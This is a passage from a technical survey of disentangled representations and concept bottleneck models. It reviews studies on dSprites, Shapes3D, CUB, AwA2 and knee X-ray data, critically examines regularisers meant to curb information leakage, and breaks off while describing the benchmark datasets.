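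The factors are also independent of each other, so knowing the floor colour does not help predict the wall colour. In photographs of birds, by contrast, one attribute often predicts another.

### Separating factors without labels

Researchers first used these datasets to study whether a network can discover the factors by itself. The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, typically ten, and its decoder tries to redraw the image from them. For each number the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. A variant called the β-VAE minimises

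$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the encoder's output distribution $q$ is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, under which the ten numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It is zero for a number that doesn't depend on the image, which has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and 3.8 nats for one with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. A higher $\beta$ increases the penalty for encoding information about the image, which is meant to push the encoder towards representing each factor with a separate number. Two other variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise statistical dependence among the numbers instead.

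Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can be guaranteed to work. Suppose size and colour correspond to two independent, normally distributed numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

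The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$, but each mixes size and colour. A decoder that first converts $u$ and $v$ back into $z_1$ and $z_2$ produces the same images, so we cannot tell from the images alone which pair is right. The theorem extends this to any independent factors with a probability density, and there are infinitely many such mixtures.

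In practice, the network's architecture might still favour the right solution. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. They rated the results with several disentanglement scores. One of the most common, DCI disentanglement, uses a second model that predicts the factors from the representation. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of unit $i$'s importance in that model that goes to factor $j$. With $k$ factors, the unit's score is

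$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

A unit scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. On Shapes3D, a unit that matters equally for two of the six factors and not at all for the others scores $1-\log_6 2\approx0.61$. The model's score is a weighted average of its units' scores.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Choosing among runs without labels was also hard. When Locatello and colleagues applied the best-scoring settings from one dataset to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time.

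Methods have improved since then. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Concepts Tokenization*, measured an average DCI score of 0.61 for both FactorVAE and β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, which is the score a model would get if every unit mixed two factors equally. Their own network, in which the units cannot exchange information while reading the image, scored 0.88. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) describes a method that recovers all six Shapes3D factors and varies less between seeds than the method it builds on, which often confused floor colour, wall colour and shape. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses a different kind of generative model that ranks its coordinates by how much information they carry. On dSprites, which has five factors, the information dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate, but on Shapes3D, which has six, it dropped only after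 the seventh or eighth. These results are consistent with the theorem because the new methods build in assumptions that happen to suit such images.

### Weak supervision from pairs of images

Pairs of images can supply some of the missing information. Two consecutive video frames of a robot arm, for example, usually differ in only a few factors. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that such pairs can be enough to separate the factors, even if nobody names them or marks which ones changed. The proof assumes unlimited pairs, continuous factors and a known number of changes per pair. In the earlier example of $u$ and $v$, a change in size alone would alter both $u$ and $v$ but only one of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the pairs reveal that $u$ and $v$ are mixtures.

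Their algorithm encodes both images and calculates how much the distribution of each of the ten numbers differs between them. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences and treats the numbers that fall below it as shared. If the differences were 0.1, 0.3 and 6.1, the threshold would be 3.1, and the first two numbers would be shared. The algorithm replaces each shared number with an average over the two images, and the decoder then redraws both, so the remaining numbers have to encode whatever distinguishes the images.

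On five datasets, models trained on pairs had clearly higher disentanglement scores than unsupervised ones. They usually did best with $\beta=1$, which suggests that the pairs were responsible for the separation and a stronger penalty was unnecessary. Reconstruction error on the pairs also helped identify good runs. However, the units of these models have no names, so someone still needs labels to find out which one represents size.

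### Concept labels compared with disentanglement

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared four families of methods on these datasets. The first, the CBM, had a separate group of outputs for each concept so that it could not label a shape as both a square and a heart. The second, concept-based model extraction (CME), takes a network already trained on the task and fits boosted decision trees that predict the concepts from its hidden activations. The other two were VAEs, one unsupervised and one trained on image pairs with the algorithm just described. Boosted trees then predicted the concepts from the weakly supervised VAE's representation.

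One experiment measured how many concept labels the CBM and the weakly supervised VAE needed. Kazhdan and colleagues reduced dSprites to 36,864 images and Shapes3D to 14,000. Both methods needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before average concept accuracy passed 60%, although the CBM made better use of its labels overall. Random guessing on the reduced dSprites would average only 15% across the five factors, so 60% is well above chance, but it is still low for such simple pictures and thousands of labels. The 40% figure may not hold for larger datasets, where it would mean labelling many more images.

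CME needed far fewer labels, but its concept accuracy depended on the task. Kazhdan and colleagues gave it about 500 labelled images, roughly 1% of the annotations, and used networks trained on three tasks. On dSprites, the tasks were to name the shape, to decide whether it was a heart, and to compute "heart XOR large", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. Task accuracy was high on all three, but concept accuracy fell from each task to the next as the label depended less on the exact concept values.

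A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose the network's activations preserved its answer and nothing else. The best possible concept accuracies would then be:

| Task | Shape accuracy from the answer alone | Size accuracy from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name the shape | 100% | 17% |
| Heart or not | 67% | 17% |
| Heart XOR large | 33% | 22% |

For the second task, the answer identifies every heart, but any other shape is equally likely to be a square or an ellipse. For the third, the answer gives no information about shape, because half of the shapes of each kind are large. Real networks retain more information than the answer contains, and to compute XOR they probably have to represent "heart" and "large" at some earlier layer. But task training doesn't reward a network for preserving the difference between a square and an ellipse if both lead to the same answer. Low task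 error is therefore weak evidence that someone can later extract accurate concepts. A CBM avoids this problem by training on every concept directly, including those that aren't needed to predict the label.

Kazhdan and colleagues also tested "loud" concepts, which change many pixels. They made two versions of dSprites with the same number of concepts and values, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. The positions were far apart in one version and adjacent in the other. The weakly supervised VAE learned shape, size and rotation much less accurately when the positions were far apart. The CBM was far less affected. A VAE is trained to reconstruct the image, so encoding whatever changes the most pixels reduces its loss the most, while a CBM's concept loss does not depend on how many pixels a concept changes.

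Colour had a similar effect. In a two-colour version of dSprites, the accuracy of the colour concept depended on whether green was paired with a very different colour (purple) or a similar one (turquoise). In an X-ray, a bone spur may occupy only a few pixels, so a method that learns by reconstruction could miss it even if the diagnosis depends on it.

### Do disentangled representations lead to better predictions?

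If separating the factors made later predictions more accurate, interpretability and low task error would go together. Locatello and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study by training simple classifiers to recover the factors from each representation. On dSprites, almost all the disentanglement scores rose with classifier accuracy. The relationship was weaker on Shapes3D, and even weaker or absent on other datasets, such as a set of rendered cars.

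This correlation, where it exists, is hard to interpret because a high disentanglement score may partly reflect how much information the representation contains about the factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that the scores mix disentanglement with this information when some factors depend on others. It also found that scores based on a trained predictor, including DCI, need at least about 500 examples to be trustworthy.

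Locatello and colleagues also asked whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples a classifier needs. They divided accuracy with 100 examples by accuracy with 10,000 and found no reliable relationship between this ratio and disentanglement. The ratio is a questionable measure, because a representation that gives 30% accuracy at both sample sizes gets a perfect 1.0, while one that improves from 60% to 95% gets 0.63. Locatello and colleagues also advise caution because the representations were often poorly disentangled.

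Van Steenkiste and colleagues got a more positive result on a harder task, solving puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each puzzle was a 3 × 3 grid of dSprites or Shapes3D images with the last one missing. The solver had to work out which factors stayed constant along each row and choose the missing image from six options. They trained 360 unsupervised representations and 3,600 puzzle-solving networks on top of them. Early in training, networks with more disentangled representations were more accurate, and two of the disentanglement scores predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By the end of training, at 100,000 steps, the link with disentanglement had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor.

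The "few-sample" phase of this experiment was long by ordinary standards. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the benefit lasted through about 640,000 puzzles and faded by 3.2 million. Few real datasets have millions of labelled examples, so the advantage could matter in practice for tasks that require comparing factors across images.

Recent scores on Shapes3D suggest why disentanglement helps little on simpler tasks. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026), a β-VAE scored 0.64 on DCI disentanglement and the new method scored 0.88. Yet informativeness, which measures how well a predictor can recover the factors from all the units together, was 0.997 for the β-VAE and 0.995 for the new method. The factors were almost fully recoverable from both, so a flexible predictor with enough data has little to gain from better separation. Better separation may help more when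 there is less data. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports better classification from 100 and 1,000 examples with a more disentangled diffusion model, but that model also differs from its competitors in architecture.

Disentanglement seems to help more when the test images differ systematically from the training images. Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which one factor never varied, such as images of only red objects, and tested them on images with other values of that factor. Representations with higher disentanglement scores tended to give better accuracy.

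In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) ran a related test in which a model that had seen blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares had to recognise a yellow circle. Existing models were generally poor at this, although those with higher disentanglement scores did better. Mahon and colleagues also showed that common scores can miss a factor encoded in a combination of units. For example, if a factor equals the XOR of two units, it can be determined from both together even though neither alone carries any information about it.

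### When the factors are correlated

The representations described so far all came from data with independent factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on versions of the datasets in which two factors tended to change together, as height and foot length do in people. They first proved that a disentangled model can fit such data worse than one that mixes the two factors. A VAE's prior treats its units as independent, so a model with one unit for height and another for foot length would generate many tall people with small feet, who are rare in the training data.

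Träuble and colleagues scored how entangled pairs of factors were, with higher scores meaning the factors were harder to separate. In Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle scored 0.08 when they were independent and 0.38 when they were most strongly correlated, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. On dSprites, the score for rotation and horizontal position rose much less, from 0.11 to 0.17. Standard disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not reveal this entanglement.

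A small amount of supervision removed much of the entanglement. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction of the two entangled units reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Training on image pairs often produced perfect disentanglement despite the correlation. These results support the case for concept labels, which specify what each unit should represent even when the data do not. Correlation also affects how well disentanglement scores predict accuracy. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found that most scores predicted a classifier's accuracy reasonably well when factors were independent, but that its own measure, sufficiency, was more reliable when they were not.

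### Complete, noise-free and simple concepts

On synthetic images, a CBM often loses no accuracy. Debole and colleagues trained one on 48,000 Shapes3D images with 42 yes-or-no concepts to decide whether the object was a red pill. The concepts determine the answer, and the model reached 0.99 on both task F1 and concept AUC. This result shows that a concept layer need not reduce accuracy, but it does not test what happens when the concept list omits something important.

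In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) made shape the label and left floor colour, wall colour and viewing angle out of the concept list. The remaining concepts, object colour and size, are poor predictors of shape. An ordinary CBM nevertheless had 100% accuracy on both the task and the concepts, matching a black box on the task. Two models that pass only hard concepts to the label predictor reached 29.7% on the task, where guessing among four shapes would give 25%. The CBM's soft concept values must therefore have carried information about shape, which neither its task error nor its concept error revealed.

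Newer synthetic benchmarks are designed with such gaps in mind. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses versions of dSprites and Shapes3D with correlated or missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses drawings of robots and removes a known concept to trace the effect on each type of model. In one test, a concept embedding model's vectors contained the missing foot shape, but the model made little use of it.

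The synthetic labels also contain no noise, which makes the concepts easier to learn. A model that learns size perfectly from exact labels may do much worse when it learns beak shape from crowdworkers' judgments.

The images are also unusually easy to generalise to. The datasets contain every combination of factors, so after a random split most test images have a near-identical training image, such as the same heart moved by one position. Photographs of birds rarely have such close matches, and the same concept can look quite different between photographs, as a curved beak does from the side and from the front.

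## Experiments with regularisers: what separation and compression penalties do to both errors

A concept loss does not rule out leakage, which let the Shapes3D model described above name every shape without having a concept for shape. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with a regulariser, an extra term $R$ in the training loss:

$$L=L_Y+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma R.$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A separation penalty grows when the network represents different concepts, or images with different concepts, in similar ways. A compression penalty grows when the concept values contain more information about the image than the concepts themselves do.

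A penalty restricts the model, so it cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data. Any improvement on new images must come from better generalisation or easier optimisation. Better generalisation is plausible on the bird dataset, because the usual split has only 4,796 training images for 200 species, about 24 each. A network can fit so few images by relying on incidental features such as the background, and a penalty on extra information discourages this. Separation may also prevent confused concepts, such as a "black wings" unit that responds to curved beaks because the two usually occur together in the training set.

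The same penalties can also increase both errors. Many concepts are correlated, and a model that must represent them as unrelated will represent them less accurately. If the concept list is incomplete, the label may depend on the extra information that the penalties discourage the model from keeping.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, impose separation as a hard constraint instead of a penalty. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each channel of a network to a common mean and variance. The new module also removes the correlations between channels. If the columns of $Z$ are the activations for a set of samples, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, whitening computes

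$$\psi(Z)=W(Z-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top),\qquad W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The whitened channels are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and any rotation preserves both properties. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to line up the axes with concepts. They choose a rotation $Q$ whose columns $q_j$ maximise

$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n_j}\,q_j^\top\,\psi(Z_{c_j})\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $Z_{c_j}$ contains the activations for $n_j$ example images of concept $j$. Images of airplanes should therefore score highly on the "airplane" axis. Training alternates between the ordinary label loss and this alignment, with one update of $Q$ every 20 batches. The example images can come from a separate dataset, so the main one needs no concept labels.

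The main test used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, with cropped objects from another dataset as concepts. Each of five runs used three concepts chosen at random from 80.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

No change is larger than 0.6 points. The whitened networks started from pretrained weights and trained for one more epoch (one pass through the data), which may explain the two small gains. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points.

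The small loss of accuracy is not surprising, because whitening is invertible and so discards no information, and the layer keeps all its unnamed axes. The ResNet18 layer that Chen and colleagues studied most closely has 512 axes, and only a few are named. The label prediction can rely on the others, which a concept bottleneck would not allow.

Whitening raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions) from 71.65% to 72.26% on 9,058 images of skin lesions. The sampling error with about 1,800 test images is about one point, so this gain could easily be chance. Shuffling the axis for "age under 20", one of the two named concepts, between images barely changed the loss, so that concept contributed little to the gain.

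The evidence that whitening separates concepts is stronger. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts and divided it by the similarity for images of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with whitening. It was 0.85 in a third network that had an ordinary classification loss on the concept axes but no whitening, so training units to predict concepts did little to separate them.

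Full separation has a cost when concepts are correlated. Suppose "airplane" and "sky" have a correlation of 0.8. If two scores must be uncorrelated with each other, their average correlation with their own concepts can be at most

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+0.8}+\sqrt{1-0.8}\big)\approx0.89,$$

and at this optimum each score still has a correlation of 0.45 with the other concept. Chen and colleagues raise the problem themselves, with the same pair of concepts. They suggest allowing correlations within a group of related axes and removing them only between groups.

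### GlanceNets

Whitening leaves the unnamed axes connected to the label. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, remove that connection by combining concept labels with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that the previous section described. The encoder's output has two parts, $z_J$ for the concepts and $z_{-J}$ for everything else, and a linear layer predicts the label from $z_J$ alone. In outline, the loss combines four terms:

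$$L=L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}+L_Y(z_J)+\lambda\,L_C(z_J).$$

The autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including the background and lighting. The second part of the code can store these details without affecting the label, so the design moves the extra information there instead of deleting it.

GlanceNets also check whether an input resembles the training data and give no label if it does not. This complicates comparisons of task error. A model that labels 90 of 100 inputs, 81 of them correctly, has an accuracy of 90% on the inputs it labels but only 81% overall, so a fair comparison has to count the unlabelled inputs.

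Marconato and colleagues report that GlanceNets trained with concept labels achieve better *alignment* than earlier concept-based models, meaning that their units correspond more closely to the factors that generated the data. They also report that spurious concepts no longer affected predictions unintentionally. A better-aligned model need not have a lower task error. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes GlanceNets as the only concept bottleneck model that explicitly optimises for alignment, but lists their need for a moderate number of annotations as a drawback. GlanceNets may also learn small details poorly when another factor changes many more pixels, a weakness that Kazhdan and colleagues found in other autoencoders.

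### The concept orthogonal loss and the extra label head

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, made two changes to the joint CBM. Their cooperative CBM, or coop-CBM, has an extra output (a "head") that predicts the label directly from the features $q$ that the concept predictor uses. This head only helps to train the features, and the final label still comes from the concepts alone. The second change is the concept orthogonal loss, which they add to the other losses:

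$$L=L_Y+\lambda L_C+\beta L_{Y'}+\gamma L_{\text{COL}},\qquad L_{\text{COL}}=(1-d_1)+\kappa\,|d_2|.$$

Here $L_{Y'}$ is the extra head's label loss. For two images $i$ and $j$, the orthogonal loss uses the cosine similarity of $q_i$ and $q_j$. The term $d_1$ covers pairs of images that have the same value for a concept, and $d_2$ covers pairs with different values. The loss pushes $d_1$ towards 1 and $d_2$ towards 0. (The paper writes both as sums, but these targets make sense only for averages.)

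Despite its name, the loss separates images rather than concepts. It does not require the direction for "curved beak" to be orthogonal to the direction for "black wings". A pair of birds with the same beak but different wings counts in both $d_1$ and $d_2$, so the loss pulls their features together and pushes them apart at once. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge this and suggest that the network learns many sparse features, each for a particular combination of concepts, which the last layer can add up to predict each concept.

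The experiments tested the models on birds, animals from the AwA2 dataset, microscope images of 13 types of cancer (TIL) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The TIL concepts came from metadata such as the patient's age and the tumour's size. The CelebA task was to classify gender, and blond hair was a misleading clue because most people with blond hair were women.

| Task accuracy | CUB | AwA2 | TIL | CelebA |
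|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 82.3% | 96.2% | 51.1% | 96.5% |
| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 94.7% |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6% | 96.6% | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 97.0% | 54.2% | 95.9% |
| *Gain from the extra head* | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| *Gain from the orthogonal loss* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On the first three datasets, the extra head accounts for at least three quarters of the improvement over the joint CBM, and the model with this head beats the black box even without the orthogonal loss. On CelebA, the black box remains ahead, although it did worse than the full model (76.3% against 82.0%) when the test set included more blond men. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report task accuracies for the orthogonal loss only when it is combined with the extra head, so its effect on the task error of an ordinary CBM is unknown.

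The orthogonal loss probably improves accuracy slightly, though tuning could produce a gain of the same size. It raised average accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.9 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered ordinary tests, misleading clues, corrupted images and noisy concepts. However, the gain of 0.8 points on TIL is no larger than the reported spreads of 0.8 and 0.9, and the paper does not state how many runs these spreads come from. Changing the weights of the losses moved bird accuracy between 83.0% and 84.2%, a wider range than the orthogonal loss's gain of 0.5 points.

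The effect on concept error is much larger. On the birds, the orthogonal loss raised coop-CBM's concept accuracy from 93.9% to 97.3%, cutting the error by more than half. The joint CBM improved from 93.2% to 96.4%, but an independently trained CBM already reached 96.6% without the penalty and 97.2% with it. Most of the joint model's gain therefore recovers accuracy lost through joint training. A larger concept weight might also have recovered some of it, since Koh and colleagues found that joint bird models with a low weight favour the task over the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used a weight of 0.01 and report no results for a higher weight without the orthogonal loss. They also used 0.01 for the concept embedding model, although its creators used 5, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the comparison.

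The extra head's benefit may come partly from leakage. When Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou kept only a tenth of the bird concepts (about 31), task accuracy was 33.6% with independent training, 75.2% for the joint CBM and 81.4% for coop-CBM. So few concepts probably could not support nearly the accuracy of a black box unless their scores also carried other information about the species. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested for leakage by rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 at test time, which lowered the full model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. But they used the complete list of concepts, which is detailed enough to identify a species without leakage.

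They also duplicated some or all of the concepts to see whether correlated concepts would cause problems. Bird accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%. This is weak evidence that correlated concepts are harmless, because the orthogonal loss compares pairs of images and does not separate a concept from its copy. Duplicating every concept leaves the averages $d_1$ and $d_2$ unchanged. A better test would use two concepts that usually occur together and measure accuracy on the images where only one is present.

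### Information-bottleneck penalties

Compression penalties limit how much the concept values reveal about the image. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, start from the objective

$$\max\; I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;C),$$

where $Z$ stands for the network's internal features and $C$ for its predicted concepts. The concepts should depend strongly on the features and predict the label well, but otherwise contain as little as possible about the image $X$. Galliamov and colleagues derive two losses from this. The first, IB-E, estimates the last term directly and minimises

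$$L_Y+L_C+\beta\,I(X;C).$$

The second, IB-B, replaces it with an entropy term:

$$L_Y+(1-\beta)\big(L_C-H(C)\big).$$

Both versions also make the concept scores random. For each concept, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the label predictor receives a sample from the distribution they define. IB-B calculates $H(C)$ from the standard deviations, so it rewards the network for adding noise. Noisy scores can carry less information.

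Galliamov and colleagues added the penalties to seven kinds of concept model. The table shows the soft, jointly trained CBM and IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained to respond well to interventions. The aPY dataset has 32 classes of everyday objects and animals. Each cell gives the accuracy without a penalty, with IB-B and with IB-E.

| Dataset (black-box accuracy) | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
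|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (91.9%) | Soft joint CBM | 95.6 / 96.1 / 95.8 | 70.8 / 72.7 / 72.6 |
| CUB | IntCEM | 95.4 / 95.7 / 95.9 | 75.9 / 77.8 / 77.3 |
| AwA2 (89.3%) | Soft joint CBM | 97.9 / 97.8 / 98.0 | 87.6 / 87.8 / 87.4 |
| AwA2 | IntCEM | 97.9 / 97.7 / 98.2 | 88.4 / 88.4 / 88.6 |
| aPY (86.6%) | Soft joint CBM | 96.7 / 96.6 / 96.8 | 79.7 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| aPY | IntCEM | 96.7 / 96.6 / 97.1 | 86.9 / 86.8 / 87.7 |

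Galliamov and colleagues conclude that the penalised models consistently outperform the originals. This is true of task accuracy on the birds, where the penalised models did better in all 14 comparisons. On AwA2, task accuracy rose in six of the 14 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, while concept accuracy fell in 12. The largest gain, about six points for the soft joint CBM on aPY, is well outside the reported spread.

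The gains on birds look less secure once training time is considered. The CBMs in the table trained for 100 epochs. Training for 1,000 epochs raised the unpenalised model's accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalties added 1.1 to 1.5 points to that, so longer training helped far more than either penalty. The best penalised CBM reached 81.0%, still 11 points behind the black box. That black box is unusually strong, since Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's reached 82.3% on the same birds.

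The baseline figures come from earlier publications, although Galliamov and colleagues found that their reruns were within one standard deviation of these figures. For IntCEM, a rerun with the same type of network gave 76.2% instead of 75.9%, which slightly reduces the gain. The reported spreads over five runs also seem too small, because for a CBM with hard concepts and independent training, one table gives an accuracy of 69.1% with IB-E and another gives 67.9%, both with a spread of 0.0.

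It is also unclear whether compression caused the gains. When Galliamov and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the soft joint CBM's bird accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. If the penalty were responsible, making it nine times stronger should have changed accuracy more. The random concept scores are another possible cause, since noise during training is a common way to reduce overfitting. A run with noise and $\beta=0$ would help separate the two explanations, but the sweep did not include one.

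In IntCEM, the penalties reduced $I(X;C)$, the mutual information between inputs and concepts, as intended. In the soft joint CBM they increased it and accuracy still improved, so a reduction in total information cannot explain this model's lower task error. Galliamov and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the ordinary CBM compresses too much and loses useful features, while the penalised one keeps what predicts the label.

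Their theoretical argument does not fill the gap. It proves that the penalty lowers an upper limit on the test loss if

$$\beta<\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2NA}},\qquad A=\mathrm{KL}+\log\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and KL measures how far training moves the weights from a distribution fixed in advance. With 4,796 bird images and 95% confidence, $A$ is at least 7.9, so $\beta$ must be below about 0.002. The main experiments used 0.5.

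A badly implemented penalty can also substantially reduce accuracy. In its original form, IB-B reduced the soft joint CBM's task accuracy on birds to 60.8% and its concept accuracy to 93.4%. Galliamov and colleagues traced this to unstable training of the image encoder. Once they stopped the entropy term from changing the encoder, task accuracy rose to 72.6%.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

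Almudévar and colleagues penalise something more specific, the information that a unit contains about the image beyond its own concept, $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$. Their minimal CBM does this by pulling each unit $z_j$ towards a fixed target for each concept value:

$$R=\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2,\qquad t_j=\begin{cases}+3&\text{if the concept is present}\\-3&\text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

If two photographs have logits of 3 and 6 for "curved beak", as in the first section's example, the penalty pulls both towards 3.

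Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. Half the average squared distance from the target is then an upper limit, in nats, on the unit's extra information. An average squared distance of 0.1 allows at most 0.05 nats per unit, but across 112 units this could add up to 5.6 nats, more than the 5.3 needed to identify one of 200 equally common species. A penalty may therefore have to be very strong to stop many small leaks from together revealing the label.

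Almudévar and colleagues deliberately used incomplete concept lists and tried three penalty strengths. MPI3D is another synthetic dataset, and its label is the object's shape, as on Shapes3D. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Task accuracy | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
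| CBM, no penalty | 100.0% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Weak penalty | 100.0% | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Medium penalty | 32.2% | 46.0% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Strong penalty | 30.1% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy hardly changed. It was 100% on both synthetic datasets at every penalty strength, and the strong penalty lowered it by only half a percentage point on CUB and AwA2. On Shapes3D, task error rose from 0% to about 70% with no change in concept error.

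The strong penalty lowered accuracy on the synthetic tasks almost to that of the models with hard concepts, which scored 29.7% on Shapes3D and 24.2% on MPI3D. This drop is expected given the accuracy ceiling for incomplete concepts. Accuracy fell much less on photographs, where the concepts carry more information about the label. The bird model, for example, still had 12 of the 27 attribute groups.

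Almudévar and colleagues argue that this fall in accuracy should not count against the method, because the ordinary CBM's higher accuracy came from information outside its concepts. That is a good reason to distrust the ordinary model's explanations. But the penalised model still gives fewer correct labels, and someone who needs correct labels would do better to add the missing concepts than to rely on the penalty.

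The table gives little evidence that compression reduces overfitting. The only gain over the unpenalised CBM is 0.7 points on CUB with the weak penalty, where the reported spreads are 0.2 and 0.6. The same penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AwA2. The unpenalised CBM was also trained without noise, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

The penalty's strength is hard to choose because a search for the lowest task error tends to favour a penalty that is too weak to work. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed most of what the units revealed about the unlisted floor and wall colours. But task accuracy stayed at 100%, far above what the concepts can support, probably because the units still encoded the shape. Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing the strength by how closely similarities between the units' values match similarities between the concept labels. This measure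 requires no labels for the missing concepts, and it tracked the amount of extra information on all five datasets, with absolute rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95.

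## Benchmarks with human-labelled concepts: knee X-rays, CUB, AwA2 and CelebA

On photographs, the ordinary CBMs in the last section scored anywhere from slightly above their black-box baselines to 21 points below them. Some of this spread comes from the datasets, which differ in who labelled the concepts and in how fully the concepts determine the label. The rest comes from how researchers trained the models and which black-box baselines they chose.

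### The four datasets

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. No patient appears in both the training and test sets. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, and a third helped settle the more important disagreements. The ten concepts are grades for bone spurs, abnormally dense bone and narrowed joint space at different places in the knee. Two readers also graded joint space, but only one graded the other signs.

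These concepts should be nearly complete, because radiologists use the same signs to decide the grade. Radiologists graded most of the signs only in people who had a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some point. For everyone else, the processed data record those signs as absent, with a value of zero. Since everyone else had a grade of 0 or 1, these zeros partly restate the label, which makes the concepts even more complete. The zeros also make it impossible to tell most knees with grade 0 from those with grade 1, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades into a scale from 0 to 3.

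The crowdworkers who labelled the CUB birds were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous (reddish brown). Taking the majority vote within each species removes such disagreements, but it also gives males, females and young birds the same description even when they look different. The 112 class-level concepts are complete, as the theory section noted, but the labels for individual photographs are much less informative. When Saralajew and colleagues gave these individual labels to a classifier, it identified only 37.5% of the test birds.

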